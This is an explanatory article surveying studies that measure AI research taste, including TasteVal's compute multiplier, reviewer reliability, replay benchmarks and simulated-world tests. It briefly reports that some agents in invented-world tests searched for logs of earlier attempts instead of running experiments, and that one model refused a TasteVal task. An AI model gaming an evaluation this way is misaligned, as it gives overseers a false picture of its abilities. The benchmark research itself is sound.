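In the first study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers to write one idea each for a new way of prompting language models. For each of the same topics, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 ideas, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked them to find the best. A language model rewrote all the ideas in the same style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing who or what had written them.

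On a scale of 1 to 10, the agent's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The overall scores were close, at 4.85 for the agent's ideas and 4.68 for the human ones. The human ideas may not have been the researchers' best, since 37 of the 49 writers came up with theirs on the spot.

The reviewers' overall scores had a correlation of 0.85 with their excitement about an idea, but only 0.10 with its feasibility. Reviewers agreed only 56% of the time about which ideas were among the best and which among the worst, when guessing would give 50%. That is lower than the agreement at machine-learning conferences, where reviewers can see results.

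In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out these ideas. Each researcher chose a topic and was randomly assigned an idea, with 19 receiving a human idea and 24 an AI idea. They could adjust details such as the dataset but not the central method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers rated the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

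| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the work began, but lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more, but the final difference was not significant when each idea counted once. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but not that the human ideas were better.

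Part of the explanation is that some AI ideas were too ambitious to carry out in full. Six of them called for people to evaluate the model's output, for instance by recruiting native speakers of several languages, and the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. But leaving out those six ideas didn't change the result. The main difference was that after the experiments, reviewers could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. Before the experiments, many of them had assumed that the method would work and asked whether it would then be interesting.

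Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model, and newer models may well propose better ideas, but the finding about the reviewers depends less on the model. Si and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between an idea's scores before and after it was carried out. For AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, so the ideas that had most excited reviewers tended to become the less exciting projects. This is a serious problem for any test that scores taste by experts' opinions of untested ideas, and a reason to run the experiments a model chooses, as TasteVal does.

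In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals that people had picked from a set of 40 in the real selection round for Anthropic's fellowship. The judges didn't know that a model had written them. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last.

### Models that approve too much

Replacing the human reviewers with language models introduces another problem. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could recognise a badly designed study before anyone ran it. They extracted 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and removed the results. The conference's reviewers had rated the methods sound in 641 of these papers and unsound in 458. Twelve models then judged the proposals, first with ordinary instructions and then with instructions to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong.

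| Instructions | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| Strict | 36.2% | 19.9% |

With ordinary instructions, the models approved most proposals. Strict instructions made them reject more proposals from both groups, but hardly improved their ability to tell the groups apart. The two groups' approval rates differed by about 18 points with the ordinary instructions and 16 with the strict ones. The effect was much stronger on some models than on others. GPT-5.4 was the best judge with ordinary instructions, but rejected all 1,099 proposals with strict ones. Claude Opus 4.6 became a better judge with the strict instructions.

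The conference reviewers had read the full papers, so they may have marked some studies down for problems that the proposals didn't reveal. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the same text that the models saw. Under ordinary instructions, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. Ho and colleagues also dropped papers with middling scores and papers on which the reviewers disagreed, so the models were failing on relatively clear cases.

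How much this matters depends on how many ideas an agent can lose and still have enough to test. In this collection, 42% of the proposals were unsound. Among those that the average model approved, about 37% were unsound with ordinary instructions and 28% with strict ones. An agent that can write a thousand proposals but run only ten might use the strict filter, because it would still have plenty of sound ideas left. A team with thirty ideas and time for twenty trials would lose almost two-thirds of its sound ideas with the same filter and leave part of its computing time unused.

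## Measuring taste by results per unit of compute

Opinions about untested ideas may be unreliable, so a tester can instead run the experiments a researcher chooses and score the results. The simplest way is to give people and agents the same problem and compare their final results. RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark from Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR, did this with seven machine-learning tasks, which 61 experts attempted for eight hours at a time. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours, divided among several attempts, the experts scored twice as high.

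The agents wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, which probably explains much of their early lead. They may have chosen worse experiments and made up for it by running more of them. An end-to-end test can't separate skill at choosing experiments from skill at implementing them, because the same agent or expert does both.

TasteVal, published by Jaffe and Sherburn in October 2026, separates choosing experiments from carrying them out. The model under test, the Researcher, only describes experiments, and a second model, the Coder, runs them.

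### How TasteVal works

TasteVal has eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep private so that solutions can't end up in a model's training data. The tasks include selecting training text, training and fine-tuning language models, predicting human preferences and making models resist hostile prompts.

In one task that was written but not used, a Researcher must select 500 million tokens from about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages to train a small language model. The score is the model's average prediction error on clean text, with every language counted equally. But the collection has 1.2 billion tokens of German and only 12 million of Zulu. In a sample exchange, the Researcher starts with an equal share of each language and no filtering, which means repeating the Zulu text more than four times. It can then test whether fewer repeats or stricter filtering would do better.

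The Coder is Claude Opus 4.8 in every run, and it isn't told whether a person or a model wrote the description. It is instructed to build exactly what the description specifies and to report the results without advice. If an important detail is missing, it reports a failure instead of filling in the detail itself. A second model rejects descriptions that are vague or contain code, and a third checks the Coder's reports for research suggestions and leaked test scores.

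Each run is limited to 40 hours of computing time on one H100 and 120 hours of elapsed time. Computing time counts only while the processor is busy, so any thinking the Researcher does while it is idle counts only toward the 120 hours. It runs one experiment at a time and sees a validation score for each submission. The final result is the hidden test score of the submission it chooses.

The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They took the Researcher's role under the same limits and with the same Coder. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, but didn't let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline, whereas a model's result is an average over six attempts per task. A model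 that only matches the baseline therefore does as well as the best of about three experts, and probably better than a typical one.

### The compute multiplier

TasteVal's main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert baseline needs to reach a score ÷ computing time the model needs to reach it

Two runs rarely end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the weaker run's final score. They count the weaker run's whole budget, but only the hours the stronger run took to first reach that score.

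Suppose an expert and two models have these scores, on a scale where 0 is a deliberately naive solution and 1 is the expert's final result:

| Computing time used | Expert | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 10 hours | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 20 hours | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 40 hours | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The expert took 40 hours to reach 1.0 and model A took 10, so A's multiplier is 40/10 = 4. Model B ended at 0.8, which the expert had reached after 10 hours, so its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean of the multipliers, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another average to 1.

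A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time on the same hardware. It doesn't mean reaching it in the same time on half the hardware, because a longer run, unlike a larger cluster, gives the Researcher more chances to learn from one result before choosing the next experiment.

The rule can inflate the multiplier when an expert's run stalls. If the expert reached a final score after 10 hours and then stopped improving, a model that reached the same score in 10 hours and later beat it slightly would get a multiplier of 4, although it was no faster. This inflation doesn't seem to explain the main results. When Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the multipliers as if the runs had ended earlier, the best model's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 for every cutoff from 10 hours onward.

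The measure also stops working far from the expert's level. A model that never reaches the score of the expert's first submission gets the same multiplier however bad it is, and a model that passes the expert's best score gets no credit for further improvement. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use GPT-4 and Opus 5.0 as additional reference points. Suppose a mid-level model has a multiplier of 0.5 against the expert and 0.25 against Opus 5.0. Opus 5.0 then has a multiplier of 2 against the expert, so a newer model with a multiplier of 1.2 against Opus 5.0 gets 2.4 against the expert. This conversion rate varies as much as ninefold between tasks, so Jaffe and Sherburn calculate it separately for each one.

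### Results

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. The table shows some of them.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score (expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | — | 1.00 |
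| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model here whose interval lies entirely above 1. It refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for every model hardly changes Opus 5.5's multiplier. The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks. A model's multipliers on two tasks often differ by orders of magnitude, so a different set of eight could have given quite different averages.

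The trend is more certain than any one model's multiplier, because an unusually easy or hard task tends to affect all the models in the same way. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since then, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months for the recent rate. They place the change at the release of GPT-5.2, though the exact date is uncertain. The recent doubling time stayed near three months when they left out the newest models or changed the method of calculation.

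By contrast, a model's score after the full 40 hours, relative to the expert's, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant change of pace.

### Why both trends can hold

In the example with the two models, each doubling of computing time adds 0.1 to a score. Model A is 0.2 ahead of the expert, which is worth two doublings, so its multiplier is 4 even though its final score is only 20% higher. In general, if each doubling adds *b* to the score, a researcher who is ahead by *d* has a multiplier of

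2^(d/b)

The smaller the gain from extra computing time, the more a given lead is worth.

The real figures fit this pattern. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the final score rose by 0.44, while the multiplier rose about eightfold, or three doublings. The score therefore rose by roughly 0.14 per doubling.

The same arithmetic may explain much of the acceleration. A score that doubles every 14.6 months rises by about 0.014 a month when it is 0.3 and by about 0.047 a month when it is 1. If a gain of 0.14 always doubles the multiplier, the multiplier's doubling time falls from about ten months to three, without any sudden change in how fast the models' final results improve. This calculation is rough because real score curves are unlikely to have the same slope everywhere.

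The more useful measure depends on what the team with the H100 needs. If the team has to match an expert's result quickly, Opus 5.5 would save it more than half of the 40 hours. If the team will use all 40 hours anyway, it can expect a final improvement over the naive solution about 14% larger than the best expert's.

### How models and experts worked

The experts proposed about 49 experiments per run and Opus 5.5 about 24. The experts usually changed one thing at a time, whereas Fable 5.1 often put several training runs into one experiment. This may be why Fable 5.1 cancelled fewer than one experiment per run, compared with more than five for the experts.

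Models were also worse than the experts at telling whether a result was more than noise. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 seldom repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Its multiplier was still above 1, perhaps because the tasks were designed to have low-noise scores. Skipping repeats would probably do more harm in noisier research.

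Newer models made better use of a long run. After the first 30 hours, Fable 5.1 still found an improvement in 43% of its runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5. Older models such as o1 often spent the rest of their budget adjusting the settings of their first working solution.

Thinking longer also seems to help. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 with low reasoning effort, 0.97 with medium and 1.29 with the maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn then made it keep working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. This made it an estimated 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary maximum setting, though the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, and it cost 53% more. In these runs, the model often wrote a numerical prediction before an experiment and listed the results that would make it stop early.

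Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction separately, using 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. A model read the description of an experiment, along with the previous experiments in that run and their scores, and predicted the next score. The error for each prediction was

|predicted score − actual score| ÷ average change between earlier consecutive scores

capped at 2. Predicting that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, which Jaffe and Sherburn estimated by rerunning 24 of the experiments nine times each. The models have closed about half of the gap between these two numbers.

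The models' forecasting error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year, while the compute multiplier rose eightfold in less than a year. So better forecasting is unlikely to be the main reason models now choose better experiments, at least if this test measures the kind of forecasting that matters.

Separating the Researcher from the Coder could have hidden some of a model's taste, since a Researcher that can't read the code may miss useful clues. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80, not clearly different from the 0.84 it got when the jobs were separate. Working alone, it did about three times as many training runs but checked its score about half as often, and it was slightly more likely to act on random variation in the validation score.

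### When the score is hidden

Every TasteVal task has a fast, reliable score, which researchers often lack. Jaffe and Sherburn made harder versions of four tasks by withholding the validation data and the scoring method. They told the Researcher only that its submission would be scored on unseen data.

| Model | Multiplier with the score | Multiplier without it |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
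| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |

Hiding the score roughly halved both multipliers, though neither drop is statistically significant with only four tasks. The comparison also favors the experts, who had the score and would presumably have done worse without it.

Both models responded by building their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it expected the hidden data to be. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data for testing, and the resulting scores often predicted the real ones poorly. Deciding what to measure is part of taste in most research, but the Researcher doesn't make that decision in the standard version of TasteVal.

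### Taste or metric optimization?

This leaves TasteVal open to the objection that it measures how well a model can improve a given number, which is optimization and not taste. Jaffe and Sherburn supply some of the evidence for this themselves. They had Fable 5.0 sort 540 of the models' chosen submissions by how new the method was:

- *Tuned* submissions used an existing recipe with adjusted settings.
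- *Composed* ones combined published components in a new way.
- *Modified* ones changed the structure of at least one component.
- *Invented* ones contained a component that did not exist in the literature.

None of the 540 was invented, nor were any of about 1,600 experiments, including failed ones, from the most successful runs. Most submissions were tuned in runs with a multiplier below 0.5 and composed in runs above that level. Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that progress has come mainly from "shallow and moderate optimization".

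But the experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Forty hours on one processor may be too little for invention to be worthwhile, in which case the test can't show whether the models are capable of it.

Improving a given number can also take a lot of judgement, because the Researcher has to think of an experiment, decide that it's worth the time, and work out what the result means. The objection is right about problem selection and the choice of measure, but it goes too far if it denies that TasteVal measures taste at all, since selecting experiments and interpreting their results are part of taste.

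It's less clear which of these skills accounts for the models' success. TasteVal has no version in which the Researcher proposes several experiments and the Coder runs one at random. Foster and colleagues made that comparison with a different agent, and choosing at random among the model's proposals worked almost as well as choosing carefully. Opus 5.5 may likewise lead mostly because it proposes good experiments, and may have little skill at picking the best of them.

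Jaffe and Sherburn also say that the multipliers may be too high for real AI research, which uses far more than one processor, needs coordination between researchers and seldom has such a convenient score. On the other hand, they say they made little effort to get the best out of the models. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly in wages. A lab could spend some of that difference on more thinking or repeated attempts.

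The ability to choose problems may be improving more slowly than the skills TasteVal measures, and progress may slow once combining known methods stops being enough. Progress could also speed up if AI companies start training their models for this kind of taste, which they may not be doing yet. Forecasters who put the three-month doubling time directly into their models of AI progress have to assume that it also holds for research on a much larger scale.

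### Replaying experiments that people have already paid for

Testing one model on TasteVal takes 48 runs and up to 1,920 hours of computing. Replaying old experiments avoids this computing because their results already exist. In *Advancing Model Research in AgentX*, researchers who build recommendation systems turned 473 recorded experiments into six replay tests.

The record shows which experiments built on which. At the start, an agent sees only the experiments that require no earlier work. It can read each experiment's proposed code change but not its result. When it selects an experiment, it gets the recorded scores, and experiments that depended on it may become available. An experiment that combines two methods becomes available only after the agent has selected both of the original experiments.

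The researchers compared five ways of selecting up to 20 experiments and ran each one three times. They measured a model's quality by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example, such as something a user clicked, above a random negative one. The table shows the largest test, with 348 experiments, and a small one with 21.

| Selection method | Best AUC found, large test | Selections needed to find the best model, small test |
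|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.7823 | 18.0 |
| Build on the best result so far | 0.7791 | 13.3 |
| Fixed rotation of experiment types, agent picks within each | 0.7807 | 14.7 |
| Bandit method picks the type, agent picks within it | 0.7825 | 16.7 |
| Agent picks freely | 0.7800 | 10.7 |

No method was consistently best. An agent that could choose freely was the fastest in the small test but did worse than random selection in the large one. The bandit method led narrowly in the large test, mainly because of one lucky run. The differences in that test were also small compared with the noise, since repeated runs of identical code had a standard deviation of 0.0022.

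Random selection probably did well because the list was already good. People and agents had chosen the experiments on it, often to extend promising work, so picking at random still benefited from their taste. In the production records for the same setting, 95% of the experiments with valid results beat the starting model. The agents' nine runs in the large test also never reached any of its 83 combinations, because the agents never selected all the experiments that a combination required. They seem to have missed the value of an experiment that opens up later ones, as the check for a corrupted test set did in the earlier example.

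More fundamentally, replay can't score an experiment nobody ran. An agent can't try an original idea, so replay tests how well the agent picks from other people's ideas.

### Invented worlds

A simulated world removes this limit. The agent can run any experiment the simulation allows, and the tester, having written the rules, knows the right answer. BoxingGym, which Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues introduced in 2025, has ten simulated environments based on scientific models. It can score an experiment by its expected information gain, which measures the quality of the choice whatever result the agent happens to get. Gandhi and colleagues found that GPT-4o, one of the leading models at the time, struggled both to design experiments and to work out the underlying model.

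An agent tested on real science can still get the answer from memory if it recognises the model. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) avoids this by using invented laws that don't hold on Earth. Its five worlds resemble chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and a system of causes and effects, and each has about five hidden rules. An agent called Albert explores a world for up to 24 hours, using three to six instruments, and then submits a theory. Separate parts of Albert propose hypotheses, choose which one to test, and carry out the experiment.

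GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. These results are the best of three attempts. The scoring does not penalize false rules, so a theory with three correct rules and two false ones scores as well as one with only the three correct rules.

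The number of rules found is also a poor measure of how well an agent chooses experiments, because an agent that runs hundreds of careless experiments can find the same rules as one that runs ten good ones. In Rowstron and Chadha's second test, the agent looks for the best alloy by setting 40 quantities, and each experiment gives noisy measurements of four properties, such as hardness. Each experiment after the first 15 lowers the agent's final score. The simulator scores the chosen alloy without noise, so a lucky measurement doesn't raise the score.

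When the agents could write their own code, Gemini 3.1 found the best alloys on average but used about 159 experiments per run. GPT-5.4 used about 35 and found somewhat worse alloys. Gemini's programs tended to search the whole space with elaborate statistical models, while GPT-5.4's tended to make small changes to the best alloy so far. Which approach scores higher depends on how much each experiment counts against the score, which Rowstron and Chadha had to choose. The compute multiplier doesn't require that choice, because it compares how much computing two researchers used to reach the same score.

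In early runs in invented worlds, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments, so Rowstron and Chadha had to isolate each run. They also worry that worlds designed with the help of AI models may be unusually easy for AI models to understand.

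## Judging choices in research that has no score

An alloy simulator can grade a choice of experiment because its designers know the right answer, which nobody knows in most research. An experiment may produce a clear number, but the number doesn't show whether the experiment was worth running, so that has to be judged separately. In most recent studies, another language model makes that judgment.

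### Running everything the agents propose

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) set up a prospective test of this kind. Six models each read seven new papers on language processing, along with the papers' code, once working alone and once as a small team. For each paper, they proposed five inexpensive experiments, each meant to show whether a direction deserved a larger study. They named a statistic for each experiment and a threshold it should pass, then estimated the probability of passing and ranked the five experiments by how worthwhile they were.

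A separate coding agent attempted every experiment, including those ranked last, with up to 45 minutes on one processor. It therefore ran the alternatives to the first choice, whose results researchers usually never see. Three models audited each result for soundness and value, and two searched for earlier work that had already answered the question. Three models later judged whether each idea went beyond the paper and estimated how many of ten researchers would have thought of it.

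| Model | Experiments | Sound, valuable and new | Beyond the paper and non-obvious | Passed own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70 | 47 | 42 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 42 | 10 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70 | 41 | 42 | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 37 | 7 | 55% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 70 | 19 | 13 | 29% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 70 | 8 | 12 | 38% |
| All | 415 | 194 | 126 | 37% |

Only 73 of the 415 experiments met both descriptions. The four larger models did about equally well on the first description, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two-thirds of the experiments that met the second.

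Their experiments also passed less often than the two Claude models' did, partly because they set stricter tests. They usually required the whole margin of error to clear the threshold, while the Claude models usually compared only the estimate with it. In one case, four agents tested the same idea, and the reviewers read all four results as support for it. Three agents set the threshold at 5 percentage points and passed, and the fourth set it at 8 and failed. Counting passes would reward agents for setting easy tests.

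The experiment the agent ranked highest of the five was the auditors' favorite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the agent had written down first was the favorite almost as often. The difference was 3 percentage points (95% interval −8 to 15), so Kanke could not show that ranking the experiments was better than taking the first one written. The order of writing may already reflect some judgement, since agents tended to write the obvious follow-ups first and the auditors ranked those higher.

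The auditors also knew the results and tended to prefer experiments that had passed, so an agent could match their favorite by picking an experiment that was likely to pass. First choices passed in 47% of cases and last choices in 29%. The first choice was no more likely than a random pick to meet the stricter standard of being sound, valuable and new.

The agents' forecasts were better than always predicting the usual pass rate, with a Brier score of 0.192 against 0.240. But a fresh copy of the same model that read only the paper and the five descriptions forecast about as well, so the agents' search through the literature and code had not measurably helped.

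Every label in rTaste came from a model, including the labels for soundness, value, novelty and obviousness. Two of the three auditors were also among the six models tested and wrote the code for the experiments. No human researchers proposed or ranked experiments, so the 38% doesn't show whether agents choose better or worse than people. The agents knew that all five experiments would run regardless of how they ranked them. Kanke notes that an agent might rank more carefully if its ranking decided what ran.

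### The next step in a project

Researchers often have to decide where to look when something goes wrong in the middle of a project. Anthropic took 129 such moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude in early 2026, on problems such as a training run that kept crashing. In each, the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. Anthropic showed various models only the work before the detour and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. The judge preferred the step from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the step from Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

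Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so these percentages don't show that Mythos Preview chooses better than the researchers. Suppose a researcher and a model each independently pick a good next step 70% of the time. If a coin toss settles ties, each wins half of all comparisons. But the model wins 85% of the comparisons in which the researcher picked badly, and 35% of those in which the researcher picked well.

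Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This is some evidence against bias, because a judge that simply favored Claude's answers would have preferred them in both sets. Assuming the 20% rate applies to Mythos Preview, the model would win most comparisons overall only if more than about two-thirds of all moments resembled the detours, which seems unlikely.

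The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because both models were tested on the same moments. But the judge knew that the researcher's step had led to a detour and had to guess where the model's step would have led, since nobody tried it.

In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on decisions for which both options had been tried. They collected 502 of these forks from agents' records, 390 in software engineering and 112 in machine-learning research. Some forks came from two attempts at the same task that began in equivalent ways and then diverged, with one ending better. Others came from a single attempt in which the agent abandoned one approach and succeeded with another. The model being tested sees the work before the fork and picks a direction.

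In one question, an agent has to repair a language model after someone corrupted the table of numbers that represents its vocabulary. It can retrain that table alone, or multiply the whole table by different constants and keep the best version. Retraining reduced the model's error from about 10.5 to 7.4, while rescaling reduced it only to 10.1.

Guessing would score 25% with the options shown in both orders. The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. The models averaged 62% when a decisive fact was visible before the fork, but only 21%, slightly worse than guessing, when the choice became clear only after substantial further work.

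Letting two of the models reason for longer made almost no difference. In TasteVal, more thinking did seem to help, perhaps because a model can use the time to design a better experiment. For the hardest choices, the evidence that would settle the question doesn't exist yet, so a short trial of each option would probably help more, as pilots did when Foster and colleagues had models compare programs.

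The 59.7% doesn't estimate how often the model decides well in ordinary work, because Pan and colleagues removed the easier questions, which all four of their judge models could answer from the wording of the options alone. The labels also depend partly on luck. Suppose approach A succeeds 60% of the time and approach B 40%. If a tester runs each once and keeps only the pairs with one success and one failure, A is the one that succeeded in 69% of them, so someone who always picked the better approach would score only 69%.

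Pan and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping a question only if all four judges agreed with its label after reading the full record. Two human reviewers then checked 100 questions, and 170 of their 172 clear preferences matched the labels. But both the judges and the reviewers had seen the outcomes, so they could have mistaken a lucky result for a good decision.

The forks can also serve as training data. Pan and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model to imitate the reasoning of a copy of itself that had been given the better option. On engineering tasks outside its training set, the model's score rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. When it advised a coding agent on 41 such tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.7%. The advice covered forks from earlier runs of the same tasks, and Pan and colleagues did not compare this advice with advice from the untrained model. Some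 of the gain may therefore come from telling the agent where the important decisions were.

### Learning from researchers' records

Human projects also leave records of decisions, though papers omit most of those decisions. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, recovered 13,271 decisions from the code histories of 599 machine-learning projects. They used a language model to group the small changes in each history into larger decisions, such as adding a dataset or replacing part of a method.

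A model then wrote general lessons from 19 of the projects. A small Gemini model received these lessons and had to predict the next decision in 134 other projects after seeing the first one, two or three decisions. A judge model awarded up to two points if the prediction concerned the same part of the project as the real decision, and up to two more if it proposed the same kind of change.

| Source of the lessons | Average score out of 4 |
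|---|---|
| No lessons | 1.33 |
| Finished papers | 1.33 |
| Decision records in scrambled order | 1.35 |
| Decision records in the real order | 1.62 |

The sequence of decisions seems to contain useful information that the finished papers leave out. But the score rewards a model for doing what the researchers did, whether it was wise or not. The researchers later abandoned or replaced almost a quarter of the recorded decisions, and a model would get full credit for repeating those mistakes.

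### Choosing the question

The tests so far mostly concern what to do once a project has a direction. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), a political science paper, makes a rare attempt to judge the quality of a question separately from the quality of the study that would answer it. Hall and Myers gave 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic summaries of 22 papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, Hall's doctoral supervisor, then asked them to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Doctoral students and language models compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's papers, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which study would teach us more about something important.

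The graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but preferred those of almost every leading model released in 2026 more than half the time. Older models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, although such states differ in many other ways. The newer models looked for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule separates otherwise similar groups.

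Some of Snyder's papers were decades old, so the models could use methods that political scientists developed later. Nobody carried out the proposals either, so they were not tested against missing data and other practical problems, as the published studies had been. When Si and colleagues had researchers carry out AI-written ideas, the ideas lost their advantage over human ones.

Most models still did worse than Snyder on the importance of the question. However, the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better, and Hall and Myers wonder whether quality is a meaningful target here. They suggest people may value a question partly because a person asked it. That can't directly explain these results, since the graders didn't know who wrote each question. Pure disagreement can't explain them either, because the models would have won about half of the comparisons if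 preferences were random. The graders must have shared some preference for Snyder's questions, unless the AI graders alone produced the result.

Agents may also choose weaker questions because they stay close to what they have just read. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* analyses 219,655 ideas from agents that each started with five related papers. About 90% of the ideas contained a method absent from the five papers, but only 10.5% contained a new research question, even though the instructions asked for novelty, in one case for ideas "unlike anything seen before". The ideas were also closer in meaning to their starting papers (a distance of 0.32) than later human papers that cited at least one of those papers were (0.41). Agents that could search for more literature moved further from the starting papers than those that couldn't.

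The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because a human paper may cite one of the five papers in passing and be about something else. Four of the five language models were also fairly small, but the fifth, GPT-5.4, produced the narrowest range of ideas and stayed closer to its starting papers than the group average. The 10.5% is harder to interpret because it has no human counterpart. Zhong and colleagues compared papers with each other and found that human authors also share problems much more often than approaches.

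The rTaste agents, which used newer models, also stayed near their starting point. According to Kanke, 44% of their experiments matched follow-ups that models listed after reading only the paper, and 5% opened a new direction. For one paper, the four larger models, working alone and in teams, all proposed the same experiment first. A laboratory that ran many such agents could get the same idea from several of them.

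Obvious experiments can still be useful. About a quarter of the rTaste experiments checked one of the paper's claims, and an agent working alone could propose and run five experiments for about $15. Checking new papers this cheaply would catch errors that human researchers rarely have time to look for, but it takes a different skill from finding a good new question.

### Knowing when to start again

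In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observed agents working on a question over several days, using a method they call shadow evaluation. An agent works on the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's own authors review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online, and the reviewers have spent months on the same problem.

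They tried this with two papers, one about controlling the personas of language models and the other about detecting when new data fall outside what a model for tables can handle. In each case, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for language-model use, and processors for its experiments. The authors rejected both resulting papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Opus 4.8 came close to the best experts in TasteVal, where it had a fixed task and a score to improve.

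Both sets of authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ones, and the agents had the technical skill to run hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Their problems began when results came back. The agents tested their most ambitious hypotheses on small, handpicked or artificial datasets, and dropped them when the tests failed.

A failed test of this kind is weak evidence. In the earlier example, a negative pilot reduced a method's chance of working from 30% to less than 9%. If the pilot detected a working method only 40% of the time instead of 80%, a negative result would reduce it only to 22%, and a better test might still be worthwhile.

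The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent had about 110 hours left, but it never tried a fundamentally new approach.

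Automatic reviewers repeatedly found serious faults in the agents' drafts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the papers were defensible but dull. They could have started again with a fresh copy of the model that had no record of the failed approaches, but they rarely did. Both runs ended with more than half of the language-model budget unspent.

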